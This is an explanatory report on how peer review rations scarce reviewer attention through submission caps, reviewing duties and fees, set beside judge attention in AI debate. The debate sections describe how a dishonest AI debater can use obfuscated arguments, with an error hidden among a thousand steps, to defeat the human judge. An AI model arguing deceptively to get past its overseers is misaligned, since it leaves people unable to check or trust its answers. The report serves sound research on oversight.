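# Submission caps, reciprocal reviewing and fees: can they protect a judge's attention in peer review and in AI debate?

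## Why do judges of papers and of AI debates run short of attention?

In peer review, independent experts examine a piece of research before a journal or conference accepts it. An editor (at a journal) or programme chair (at a conference) sends each submitted manuscript to a few experts, who report on its merits and faults, and then decides whether to accept it. The experts are almost never paid, and much of the work falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026).

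Reviewers and editors have limited time to read and check the papers other people write, and that time has become scarce. Journals, conferences and preprint servers (websites that post papers before any review) have started to ration it with limits on how many papers one person may submit, duties to review, rejection without a full reading, and fees. Researchers who study AI debate face a similar shortage. In this proposed method for supervising AI systems, two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do and has limited time to check their arguments.

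### What the labour of writing used to do

Writing a paper once took its authors months, while reading it took a reviewer hours, or days if there was a long proof to follow or code to rerun. While that ratio held, a field could more or less review its own output. The work of writing limited the number of papers, though nobody had planned it that way.

Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, describes the traditional paper as "proof of work" because reviewers took a fluent, thorough manuscript as a sign of careful research. Language models now produce such prose on demand, so length and polish no longer separate good work from bad. Kostakos gives no data for this argument, but there is some evidence for it. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites a finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that more sophisticated writing is associated with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts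 written with the help of a language model, and with a higher chance among those written without one.

Authors also used to hold papers back voluntarily, which saved reviewers' time. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) gives a simple model of this decision. Submitting to a selective journal imposes a burden *c* on the author, mostly effort and delay, and acceptance brings a reward *v*. A rational author submits only if the chance of acceptance is greater than *c*/*v*. If *v* is five times *c*, authors who think their chances are below 20% don't submit; if *v* is ten times *c*, the threshold falls to 10%.

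The same model contains a feedback loop. When submissions rise, editors must either ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less accurate ones, and either choice makes reviews noisier. A weak paper then has a better chance of being accepted, so authors who would have held back submit, and submissions rise again. This result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to expect that an overloaded system will not stabilize on its own.

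*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models what happens when the effort needed to write a paper falls towards zero but the hours available for checking stay the same. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. If a field has a total amount of attention *A* and each check uses an amount *κ*, readers can check at most *A*/*κ* papers, however many arrive. If that limit is 10,000 papers a year, a field that writes 100,000 can check only a tenth of them.

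Kuhle also works out which papers readers check. Checking is worthwhile only when the reader is unsure, so readers ignore authors with weak reputations, accept eminent authors' work unchecked, and check only those in between. This middle group shrinks from both ends as writing gets easier, until reputation alone decides what people believe. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues that shows how strongly reputation already influences referees. They sent referees one paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior colleague. Of the referees who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the junior colleague's name. If scarce attention makes readers rely more on reputation, newcomers will be harmed most.

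In this model, the checked band would widen again if AI reduced the effort of checking faster than it reduced the effort of writing. So far, the evidence suggests the opposite is happening. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the binding constraint. AI can draft papers, revise them and even write reviews at scale, but validating evidence and judging whether a result is sound and new still take a lot of effort.

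### The load at one conference

Publisher figures collected by Achim show that Elsevier received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, and that Springer Nature reported growth of more than 30% in the same year. In data from one large submission system, the share of review invitations that people accept fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, while the number of invitations more than doubled. Twice the invitations at half the acceptance rate gives about the same number of acceptances, so the shortage seems to come from demand growing while the supply of reviewers stayed roughly constant, more than from a collapse in goodwill.

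The strain on reviewers is easiest to see at machine learning conferences, because they handle a year's papers in one batch and publish their numbers. In its retrospective on the 2026 cycle, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest, reported 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. That is about 4.2 reviews per reviewer and just under four per submission.

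Submissions to ICLR rose 68% in one year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the pool of reviewers grew 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026). Not everyone in the pool filed a review. The conference also doubled its area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, from 823 to 1,634. The next cycle had about 60,000 submissions, according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026).

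Other conferences carry similar loads. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence drew nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and Verma notes that its programme committee tripled to 28,000 members.

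A conference can enlarge its committee quickly, but the new members may not be able to review well. When ICLR explained its rules for 2027, it observed that expert review needs a lot of experts, and that people at the very start of their careers may not recognise common mistakes in experimental design. The supply of attention therefore depends on judges' expertise as well as their hours, because an hour from someone who cannot spot the error helps little.

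ICLR says much of this growth came before AI tools could play any real part in research, and a field that grows fast always has more newcomers than experts. But AI has made it easier to produce what ICLR calls "paper-shaped objects", manuscripts that look like research even when the person submitting them cannot verify the main claims.

Catching an error in a paper can now take far more work than making it, as ICLR's search for invented references in 2026 illustrates. A language model can make up a citation in a moment. To catch such citations, the conference ran software that compared every reference with bibliographic databases. The software raised many false alarms, so area chairs examined what it flagged and the programme chairs then examined it again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper, even though invented references are relatively easy to check because confirming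 one requires no understanding of the science.

### Four remedies

A submission cap limits how many submissions may carry one author's name in a given period. It directly cuts the demand for attention, but without regard to quality. ICLR's 2027 limit of 20 papers per author could exclude an author's twenty-first paper even if it is the best one.

Reciprocal reviewing increases the supply of reviewers. Authors must review other people's papers, or provide someone who will, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. ICLR ties this duty to how many papers an author submits. This leaves a gap when authors are not competent to review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author on the programme committee.

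Desk rejection means that an editor or chair turns a paper away after a brief look, before full review. Reviewers then spend their hours only on the papers the editor or chair judges worth a full review. But this takes some of the editor's own time, and people make mistakes when they look briefly.

Fees and bonds leave authors to judge whether a paper is worth submitting. A submission fee is a payment that the venue keeps whatever it decides. A bond is a deposit that the author gets back if the work turns out to be sound, or at least submitted in good faith, and otherwise forfeits. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, both raise *c*, so authors with poor prospects don't submit. A bond does this more selectively, since it barely deters an author who is confident of getting the money back. If these charges work, they also reduce the demand for reviews, and a venue could increase the supply by spending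 the income on paying reviewers. Charging for submission is in effect an attempt to use money to replace the restraint that the labour of writing used to impose. Money is an imperfect substitute, because a fee also selects for authors whose institutions can pay.

### How AI debate works

AI developers commonly train a system by having people judge its outputs and rewarding it for the ones they prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. It fails when an output is too long or technical for the judge, or has a flaw too subtle for the judge to see.

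In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way round this. In the basic version, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debates take place during training, and once the system is in use it can give its answer without a debate.

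"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches, the weather by month or the case for Hawaii. They follow one line of dispute to a point that the judge can settle, so the judge reads only that line.

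Debate promises to save a judge's attention by narrowing a large dispute to one small question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical example. One AI system writes a large change to a piece of software, and a second reviews the code and claims that one function returns a wrong value. They argue until the only fact left in dispute is which version of a library the production system is running. A person can look that up quickly without having read the rest of the code. Theory suggests that, if both sides play ideally, short debates like this could settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly.

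AI debate depends on an assumption, stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent under questioning, while the honest debater needs to find only one inconsistency. They treat this as an empirical assumption that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Even short debates take a lot of time to judge when training requires a great many of them. Irving and colleagues propose training a separate model to predict the human verdict, so that people need to judge only some of the debates. This makes the judges' attention go further, but it doesn't help when the honest side in a debate cannot find the flaw.

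### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported evidence in *Debate update* against the hope that lies are easy to refute. They studied debates over physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

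Their simplest illustration asks whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest, has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and quick mathematical tests prove it, but nobody has published the factors. The honest debater says yes and cites such a test, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks some number X, and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. The honest debater knows that, but cannot say which one without knowing where the factors lie. A debater who could always say which could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

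The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, that one of its steps is wrong but it is hard to say which. The judge then hears two long arguments and two vague objections. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost any step in the dishonest one.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance. Barnes and Christiano note that anyone who can do that much checking doesn't need a debate. The two sides could write out their arguments in full and have a checker go through every line. Debate was attractive because it reduced the amount of checking, and obfuscation removes that advantage.

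Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could probably convince the judge that its own proof is of a simpler kind, in which a mistake would have shown up. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and those arguments looked like honest ones, which can also be long and fail if a single step fails.

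The problem remains unsolved in general. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw under the classic rules, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, puts the opponent's chances at no better than random guessing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since designed a protocol in which an honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument without needing much more computing power than the opponent. However, the protocol also rejects correct arguments whose conclusions depend on very small changes in each step's probability.

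### Flooding is a different problem

An obfuscated argument is a single argument that nobody can untangle, whereas flooding gives the judge more arguments than they can read, even if they could check any one of them alone. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Nihar Shah (2026), who studies peer review, lists 20 clear examples of flooding among the submissions to ICLR 2027. These papers contained blank placeholders or notes admitting that the reported results were not real. One contained a note that all its values were simulated and should be replaced with actual experimental outputs. Shah adds that such notes do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. A single sentence like this is enough to reject a paper, but somebody has to open the paper and find it. A year earlier, ICLR (2025) had reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly reworded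 variants of one paper, which gives reviewers more to read but no new content.

Flooding uses up the judge's attention, the time available for reading and checking. A venue can respond by taking fewer papers or adding reviewers. Obfuscation is a different problem because it defeats the refuter's effort to find the flaw and show it. Fewer papers or more reviewers don't help much if the person best placed to find the error has looked hard and found nothing.

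AI debate has some built-in protection against flooding. In human debating contests, speakers lose marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered, so making many weak arguments can be a good tactic. Irving and colleagues want the opposite rule for AI debaters: a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so every weak argument gives the opponent another target. But this protection depends on the judge applying the rule strictly. If a debater makes one stirring argument and one feeble one, and the opponent demolishes the feeble one, the judge may still believe the stirring one. The rule also doesn't help against obfuscation, where the opponent can't point to a flaw.

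Peer review has no opponent to point out flaws, so the reviewer must both find a flaw and judge it, and can fail at either. Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. A conference that halved its submissions would give each reviewer twice as long with each paper. That is ample time to notice an openly acknowledged placeholder, but it may be far too little to find one false step in a thousand.

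## Do caps on submissions per author reduce the load?

The current caps at the largest machine learning conferences remove few papers because hardly any authors reach them. A lower cap would remove many more, but some students would lose their only paper because a senior coauthor had already reached the cap. Caps per author also don't limit the number of authors.

### The limits in force

ICLR 2027 limited each person to 20 submissions, counting every paper that listed them as an author. Abstracts were due on 11 September 2026 and full papers on 16 September. Under the rules, ICLR would flag excess papers at the abstract stage so that authors could choose which to withdraw. If anyone was still over the limit at the full-paper deadline, the chairs would reject papers at random until every author was within it. Nobody could take a name off a paper after the abstract deadline, so coauthors had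 to agree on any removals before then.

The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) limits each author to 25 submissions, and for 2027 it says its programme chairs will reject any beyond that. According to *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), CVPR applied the same limit in 2025 by going through papers in the order they arrived and rejecting any that came in after one of their authors had reached 25. CVPR's abstract deadline fell two months after ICLR's, so an author who used both allowances could submit 45 different papers in one autumn.

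The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has set a much lower limit of five papers per author for 2027. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and expects 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. Submissions to two related conferences had just risen by 50% and 66%. STOC's 99 committee members discuss papers together before choosing, and they fear that too many submissions would make those discussions meaningless. They call the limit an experiment, and their announcement sets no procedure for handling an author's sixth paper.

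*How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) lists several similar limits outside machine learning and theory. For example, the database conference VLDB allows each author twelve papers a year and no more than two a month, and the US National Institutes of Health accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher.

arXiv, the largest preprint server, relies on volunteer moderators to check that each paper is a piece of scholarship and belongs in its subject category. Its limit applies to the person who submits a paper and ignores the other authors. Since 1 October 2026 nobody may submit more than two papers in a calendar month, and a third has to wait. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, summarised the small print. The limit covers all subject categories together, and it includes papers that the moderators reject, so a careless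 submission uses up half a month's allowance. An older rule, in place since 2024, also stops anyone from having more than three submissions in progress at once.

### Why a cap of 20 removes so little

ICLR had no cap before 2027 and publishes its submissions, so researchers can use its records to see what a cap would have done. In *Accept More, Reject Less*, Li, Song and Zhang (2025) collected 11,672 papers from ICLR 2025 and applied caps of many sizes to them, rejecting excess papers in order of submission. The table gives some of their results.

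| Cap per author | Papers removed | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 47 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 126 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 889 | 7.6% |
| 5 | 2,377 | 20.4% |
| 2 | 5,143 | 44.1% |
| 1 | 7,274 | 62.3% |

A cap at ICLR's level would have removed about 1% of the papers, and one at STOC's level about a fifth. The simulation assumes that authors would have submitted the same papers with the same coauthors. In practice, some would drop their weaker papers before the deadline. Others would leave off the name of a colleague who had reached the cap, and the load would then fall by less than the table shows.

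The next year's figures agree with the simulation. ICLR reports that fewer than 0.2% of its 2026 authors submitted more than 20 papers. If the conference had as many authors per submission as in 2025, that was at most about 130 people.

ICLR 2027 still drew about 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before, and the organisers of STOC cite this as a warning. That total does not separate papers sent to reviewers from those the chairs rejected first. At the previous year's rate of just under four reviews per paper, reviewing all of them would have taken about 234,000 reviews.

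The total might have been higher still without the cap. But some arithmetic shows how little a cap of 20 could have done. The number of papers at a conference equals the number of authors, times the average number of papers per author, divided by the average number of authors per paper. In the data that Li and colleagues collected for ICLR 2025, 38,495 authors each appeared on 1.61 papers on average, and each paper had 5.31 authors:

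38,495 × 1.61 ÷ 5.31 ≈ 11,672

A cap limits only the number of papers per author, and it affects only the few people who are near the limit. If all 38,495 authors had reached the cap of 20, they could have submitted about 145,000 papers, more than twelve times as many as they did. Even a cap of five would have allowed 36,000.

A cap on submissions per author doesn't limit growth in the number of authors. At 2025 averages, a conference with about 198,000 authors would receive 60,000 papers, even if no author came near 20. The actual growth probably came from both new authors and more papers per author. ICLR's chairs say that conferences across the field attribute much of the recent rise to papers on which no author has the record to qualify as a reviewer, so ICLR restricts those papers separately.

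A cap also lowers the number of submissions only once, while growth continues. A cap of 20 papers per author removes 1% of submissions, and a cap of five removes 20%. At ICLR's earlier growth rate of 68% a year, submissions would return to their previous level in about a week under the first cap and in a little over five months under the second. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence introduced a cap of ten papers per author for its 2023 conference, but submissions to its 2026 conference still doubled.

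ICLR's chairs wanted the cap to stop people from spamming the conference with worthless papers and from using coauthorship on a very large scale to get round the separate restriction on newcomers. This is a narrower aim than holding back growth, and a high cap may be enough to achieve it. By Li and colleagues' count, the most prolific author at ICLR had 12 papers in 2018 and 42 in 2025, and someone with AI tools could now write hundreds. A cap of 20 prevents that person from submitting them all, provided they submit under one name.

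A cap of 20 submissions per author would probably have kept out little good research. Many of the authors who submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR in 2026 had acceptance rates well below the average, and none had more than 20 accepted. But the loss depends heavily on who chooses which papers to drop. If an author submits 30 papers, eight of which reviewers would have accepted, and the chairs remove ten at random, the author loses between two and three of those eight on average. An author who knows which papers are weak can drop ten of those instead and lose none of the eight.

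Some evidence suggests that authors know which of their papers are best. Shah cites an experiment at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning in which authors ranked their own submissions well. A cap that makes authors choose therefore restores a little of the restraint that the work of writing used to impose. However, coauthors do not always agree on which of their joint papers is best, and in a large group the senior member may decide.

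### The first month of arXiv's limit

arXiv's limit is much tighter than those of the big conferences, so it gives a harder test. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced it with figures for three Septembers. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The submissions of September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

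Moderators used to restrict individual authors who submitted papers faster than a person could plausibly write them. Boboris says AI has made it hard to know what rate is plausible. arXiv presents the new limit as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the limit, according to an analysis in Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years, so there is no sign of a slowdown. But one month is a short trial, and October is a day longer than September and may be a busy month anyway.

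October's record is less surprising than it sounds, because about 21,000 people submitting two papers each are enough to produce that month's total. arXiv had also tightened other rules earlier in the year (Gault, 2026). Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, and since May, arXiv has threatened to ban authors for a year for submitting careless AI-written work. Submissions kept growing after both changes.

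However, the monthly total is a poor measure of whether the limit achieves what arXiv wants. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Meanwhile, other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. Suppose the limit cuts one such author from 30 papers a month to two, while 40 newcomers submit one decent paper each. The total rises by 12, but the moderators may well have an easier month, because decent papers are quick to approve and bad ones lead to disputes. To judge the limit, we would need to know how many papers now come from people who used to submit more than two a month, what share the moderators reject, and how long the rest wait.

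The limit counts only the person who submits, so groups can easily get round it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have coauthors take turns submitting. A group of ten could then submit 20 papers a month without breaking any rule, so the limit mainly restricts people who work alone or in small teams. This does little harm if the group is a real collaboration with a lot to report, but people who produce papers in bulk can also recruit colleagues to submit for them.

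Some productive researchers object to the suspicion that limits like this cast on them. Several prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there are good explanations for their output. A flat limit applies regardless of such explanations. Under the earlier practice, each moderator decided whom to restrict and could consider them, but those decisions used up the attention that arXiv is trying to save.

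### Whose paper should go?

Counting a paper against every coauthor's cap stops group members from taking turns as the author whose cap is used, but it also makes a student's ability to submit depend on how many papers a professor has submitted. ICLR's chairs kept their cap high for this reason. They write that they struggle to imagine how one author could contribute meaningfully to 20 papers, and that they could have defended a much smaller number. But students in large groups cannot always control whether the head of the group is a coauthor, and a stricter rule at short notice would have put them at risk.

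Cao and colleagues give an example of the risk. A professor submits 26 papers to a conference with a cap of 25, and the last one is a student coauthor's only submission. If the conference keeps the first 25, it rejects the student's paper. The professor loses about 4% of their submissions, while the student loses their only one, which they may need for a job application or a thesis chapter. Rejecting any of the other 25 papers would have met the cap without affecting the student.

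Rejection by order of submission also gives each of the professor's coauthors a reason to submit before the others. ICLR's random removal takes away that incentive and cuts the student's risk of rejection under the cap in this example from 100% to 1 in 26. However, it still sometimes rejects a student's only paper when a harmless choice was available.

Cao and colleagues prove that a conference cannot always find a harmless choice of which papers to keep. They call an outcome ideal if everyone within the cap keeps all their papers and everyone over it keeps exactly the number allowed. Such an outcome always exists with one or two authors, but may not with three. Suppose the cap is one paper, and each pair among Ana, Ben and Chloe has written one paper together. No selection leaves all three with exactly one paper. If the conference keeps only Ana and Ben's, Chloe has none, and if it also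 keeps Ben and Chloe's, Ben has two.

A cap is just as awkward in a more ordinary case. If a professor has 21 papers under a cap of 20, each with a different student who has no other submission, then whichever paper is rejected, a student loses their only submission.

Since some authors may have to lose out, Cao and colleagues define two goals for spreading the harm, both based on the share of each author's papers that the conference rejects. "Individual fairness" means minimizing the largest share, which is the worst-off author's. "Group fairness" means minimizing the average share. They prove that achieving individual fairness is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case in a practical amount of time. For group fairness they propose linear programming, a standard technique that computers can run quickly even with tens of thousands of papers.

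Linear programming is fast here because it can keep a fraction of a paper. Cao and colleagues claim that the best answer with fractions always equals in value the best answer with whole papers, but Ana, Ben and Chloe are a counterexample. The program would keep half of each of their three papers, for a total of one and a half, but the conference can keep at most one whole paper. The method therefore gives a good starting point, but a conference then has to round the fractions to whole papers, and the result may not be the fairest one.

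Li and colleagues, who also worked on the fairness paper, use this kind of rounding step too, but their goal is to reject as few papers as possible while keeping every author within the cap. Their method can reject fewer papers by choosing ones that several over-limit authors share. If two professors are each one paper over the cap and have written one together, rejecting the joint paper brings both within it, whereas rejecting in order of submission may remove two papers.

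Li and colleagues report that their method reduces unnecessary rejections by up to 19%. That figure comes from ICLR 2024 with a cap of 22, where their method rejects 21 papers and the usual rule rejects 26, a difference of five papers out of 7,404. For ICLR 2025 with a cap of 20, the method reduces rejections from 126 to 111. It prevents more rejections when the cap is strict. With a cap of five, rejections fall from 2,377 to 2,100. The calculation took under a minute on a modest computer, so a conference has little reason not to use the method.

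However, every paper the method saves from rejection must be reviewed. At nearly four reviews each, those 277 papers would need almost 1,100 reviews. A conference that chose its cap to reach a certain workload would have to lower the cap further to offset these extra reviews. The method also treats all papers alike, so it may save two weak papers by rejecting a strong one, and it gives no special protection to students.

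### Charging less for papers with many authors

Shah has a more basic objection to the fixed cap. A paper counts as one full submission toward each author's limit, whether one person wrote it or ten, although the conference has one paper to review in both cases. The obvious correction is to count a paper with *a* authors as 1/*a* of a submission for each of them, but authors can then use less of their limits by adding names.

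To work out how much authors would gain from padding, Shah needs to measure what an author loses by sharing a paper. He uses a model of credit that Hodge and Greenberg proposed in 1981 and that Hagen later checked against surveys of how researchers in several fields perceive authorship. The first author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1/*H*(*a*) of the credit, where *H*(*a*) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*. The second author gets half of the first author's share, the third gets a third of it, and so on. With five authors, *H*(5) is about 2.28, and the shares are about 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%.

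Suppose a researcher has a budget of 2 and can write any number of papers. Working alone, the researcher submits two papers and gets two units of credit. Under the 1/*a* rule, the researcher can add four names to each paper, though those people contributed nothing. Each paper then uses 0.2 of the budget, so the researcher can submit ten. As first author of all ten, the researcher gets 10 × 0.44, or about 4.4 units of credit. With 19 added names per paper, the researcher can submit 40 papers and get about 11 units. Adding more names raises the total without limit, because the budget used per paper falls faster than the credit per paper.

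Padding the author list brings no advantage if the charge falls no faster than the first author's credit, so the charge must be at least 1/*H*(*a*). Shah sets the shared part of the charge at exactly this level, since a higher charge would be harder on real collaborations than necessary. He then adds a fixed part that does not shrink as authors are added, arguing that everyone listed on a paper adds to the congestion and benefits from being listed.

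The result is the Harmonic Quota Rule. The organisers choose two numbers. *N*₁ is the number of papers that someone may submit if they always write alone, and it is also each author's budget. *N*∞ is a ceiling that nobody can pass, however many coauthors they have. A paper with *a* authors costs each of them

*f*(*a*) = *N*₁/*N*∞ + (1 − *N*₁/*N*∞) × 1/*H*(*a*)

and the authors may submit it only if every one of them has that much left.

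In Shah's example, *N*₁ is 2 and the ceiling is 20, so the formula becomes 0.1 + 0.9/*H*(*a*). A paper by one author counts as 1 toward that author's cap. A paper by five authors counts as 677/1370, or about 0.49, toward each author's cap, so someone who always works in groups of five may submit four papers. The number allowed grows slowly with group size, to five papers for someone whose papers all have 20 authors and seven for someone whose papers all have 100. The researcher who padded each paper with four names would now get 4 × 0.44, or about 1.75 units of credit, which is less than the two units from working alone.

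Shah also proves that the protection holds for people who are not first author. A researcher who keeps the same place in the order of names can gain at most one extra paper's worth of credit from padding, and only because nobody can submit part of a paper. Trading authorship doesn't help either. If two people who each wrote a paper alone add each other's names, each paper counts as 0.7 toward each person's cap, so the two papers use 2.8 in total instead of 2.

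Some organisers may find the rule too strict on large teams, so Shah offers a more flexible version. Organisers choose a typical team size and decide how many papers each member of such a team may submit. If they allow two papers to people who work alone and ten to people in teams of 20, a paper with five authors counts as about 0.37 towards each author's cap. But the researcher with four invented coauthors can then submit five papers and collect about 2.2 units of credit, so padding is again worthwhile. Organisers who want to be more generous to teams than the original rule is have to accept some padding.

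The rule's weak point is its credit model, which gives the last author the least credit. In much of machine learning, the head of a group is listed last and gets a good deal of credit for it. That person loses little when the author list grows, and could still gain by adding names. Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, so readers can't tell from the order who did what. Shah leaves rules that account for these customs to later work, along with the idea of returning some quota to authors whose papers are accepted.

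The rule would help a student whose professor works mostly in large teams, because each joint paper would use less of the professor's budget. It would do little to limit growth in submissions, because every new author would bring another budget of 2 and the average author would not use all of it. The average author at ICLR 2025 had 1.6 papers with about five authors each, which would have used about 0.8 out of 2.

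## Can authors be made to supply the reviewing they use?

Unlike a cap, a duty to review can increase the supply of reviews as submissions grow. If authors supplied as many reviews as their papers used, a conference could double in size without giving anyone more work. The largest conferences have not reached this balance, because their rules require fewer reviews than the papers need and some authors don't have the expertise to review.

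### Who has to review

*What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the reviewing duty for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Every paper had to nominate a qualified "reciprocal reviewer". Anyone with four or more papers also had to serve, either as a reviewer or in a more senior role such as area chair. If a reviewer or area chair failed in their duties, the programme chairs could reject all their papers. The best quarter of reviewers received free registration.

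ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and refused requests for a lighter load. To qualify, a reviewer needed about as much research experience as a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Papers could claim an exemption, and so could individuals with four or more papers. Authors who nominated an unqualified person in good faith faced no penalty.

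For 2026, ICLR required authors with three or more papers to review at least six, and every paper needed at least one author who had registered to review at least three. One publication at a leading machine learning conference or an equivalent journal qualified an author to review. Papers with no qualified author were exempt, as were people already serving as area chairs or organisers. Authors with three or more papers could have them all rejected if they had not finished their reviews by the start of the author response period.

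ICLR kept the same loads for 2027. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Governance Outruns Analysis*, applied the new rules to the previous year's submissions. Those papers had received 75,859 reviews, and the minimum duty would have supplied 63,879, or 84%. This estimate assumes that everybody complies and that the conference uses everyone who registers, but in 2026 ICLR used only some of the people its authors had put forward.

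The work would have fallen on a minority of authors, since 81% would have owed no reviews. To see who does more than their share, Xing and Brian divide each paper's reviews equally among its authors. A typical paper had 5.7 authors and received 3.8 reviews, so each author's share is about 0.67 of a review per paper. An author who registers for their only paper must write three reviews, which is 4.45 times their share. An author with 20 papers has a share of about 13.5 reviews but owes only six, or 0.45 times their share, because the number owed stops rising after the third paper.

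Authors with three or more papers were still net contributors as a group. They would have owed about 24,000 more reviews than their share, because most of them had only a few papers. The shortfall came from the much larger number of authors who owed no reviews.

Xing and Brian propose requiring each qualified author to write about 0.87 reviews per paper, which would have supplied exactly the number of reviews needed. Someone with three papers would write two or three reviews, and someone with 20 would write 17 or 18. This is fairer, but it would give the most reviewing to people who may already have too little time for their own papers.

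### Penalties for not reviewing

A duty like this needs a penalty, because reviewers are anonymous and unpaid and the papers they neglect belong to strangers. *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, announced a mild and a severe penalty for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Late reviewers and their coauthors could not see the reviews of their own papers until the late reviews were in. At worst, they lost the first five days of the period for replying. The chairs could reject a reviewer's own papers for gross negligence, such as failing to fix placeholder reviews after a warning.

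Conferences have rarely used the severe penalty. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 11 cases at a conference with 20,518 reviewers. CVPR rejected 19 papers in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted, according to *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

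One of those conferences, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), punished 69 of its 13,048 reviewers in 2025, or about 0.5%. It acted only against people who had at least three papers to review, submitted none of the reviews despite several reminders, and gave no notice of a delay or emergency. A reviewer who submitted careless reviews on time would not have been punished. The rate could be low because the threat works, or only because the chairs set a very high bar for punishment. The chairs, the editors and an ethics committee discussed even these clear cases for two months.

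The penalty also harms coauthors who did their own reviews. Some asked EMNLP to remove the negligent reviewer's name so that their paper could go ahead, but the chairs refused because ACL's authorship rules did not allow it. Shared punishment gives coauthors a reason to press a late colleague to finish, and ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* lists early warnings to coauthors among its later changes. But a student may not be able to make a professor finish a review.

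Xing and Brian found 1,811 papers at ICLR with exactly one author qualified to review. For 899 of these, that author had at least three papers and so would have lost them all by failing to review. The team on such a paper can't replace its reviewer after the deadline.

### Papers that bring no reviewer

Rewards and penalties can't make an unqualified author into a good reviewer. At ICLR 2026, 20% of submissions had no committee member among their authors. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though it says many in this group were excellent.

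For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one paper on which no author is qualified to review, and CVPR has introduced the same limit. CVPR counts someone as qualified if they have at least one accepted paper at a listed conference or journal. It checks only the publications in their profile on OpenReview, the website that manages its submissions, so a qualified author with an incomplete profile may be counted as unqualified.

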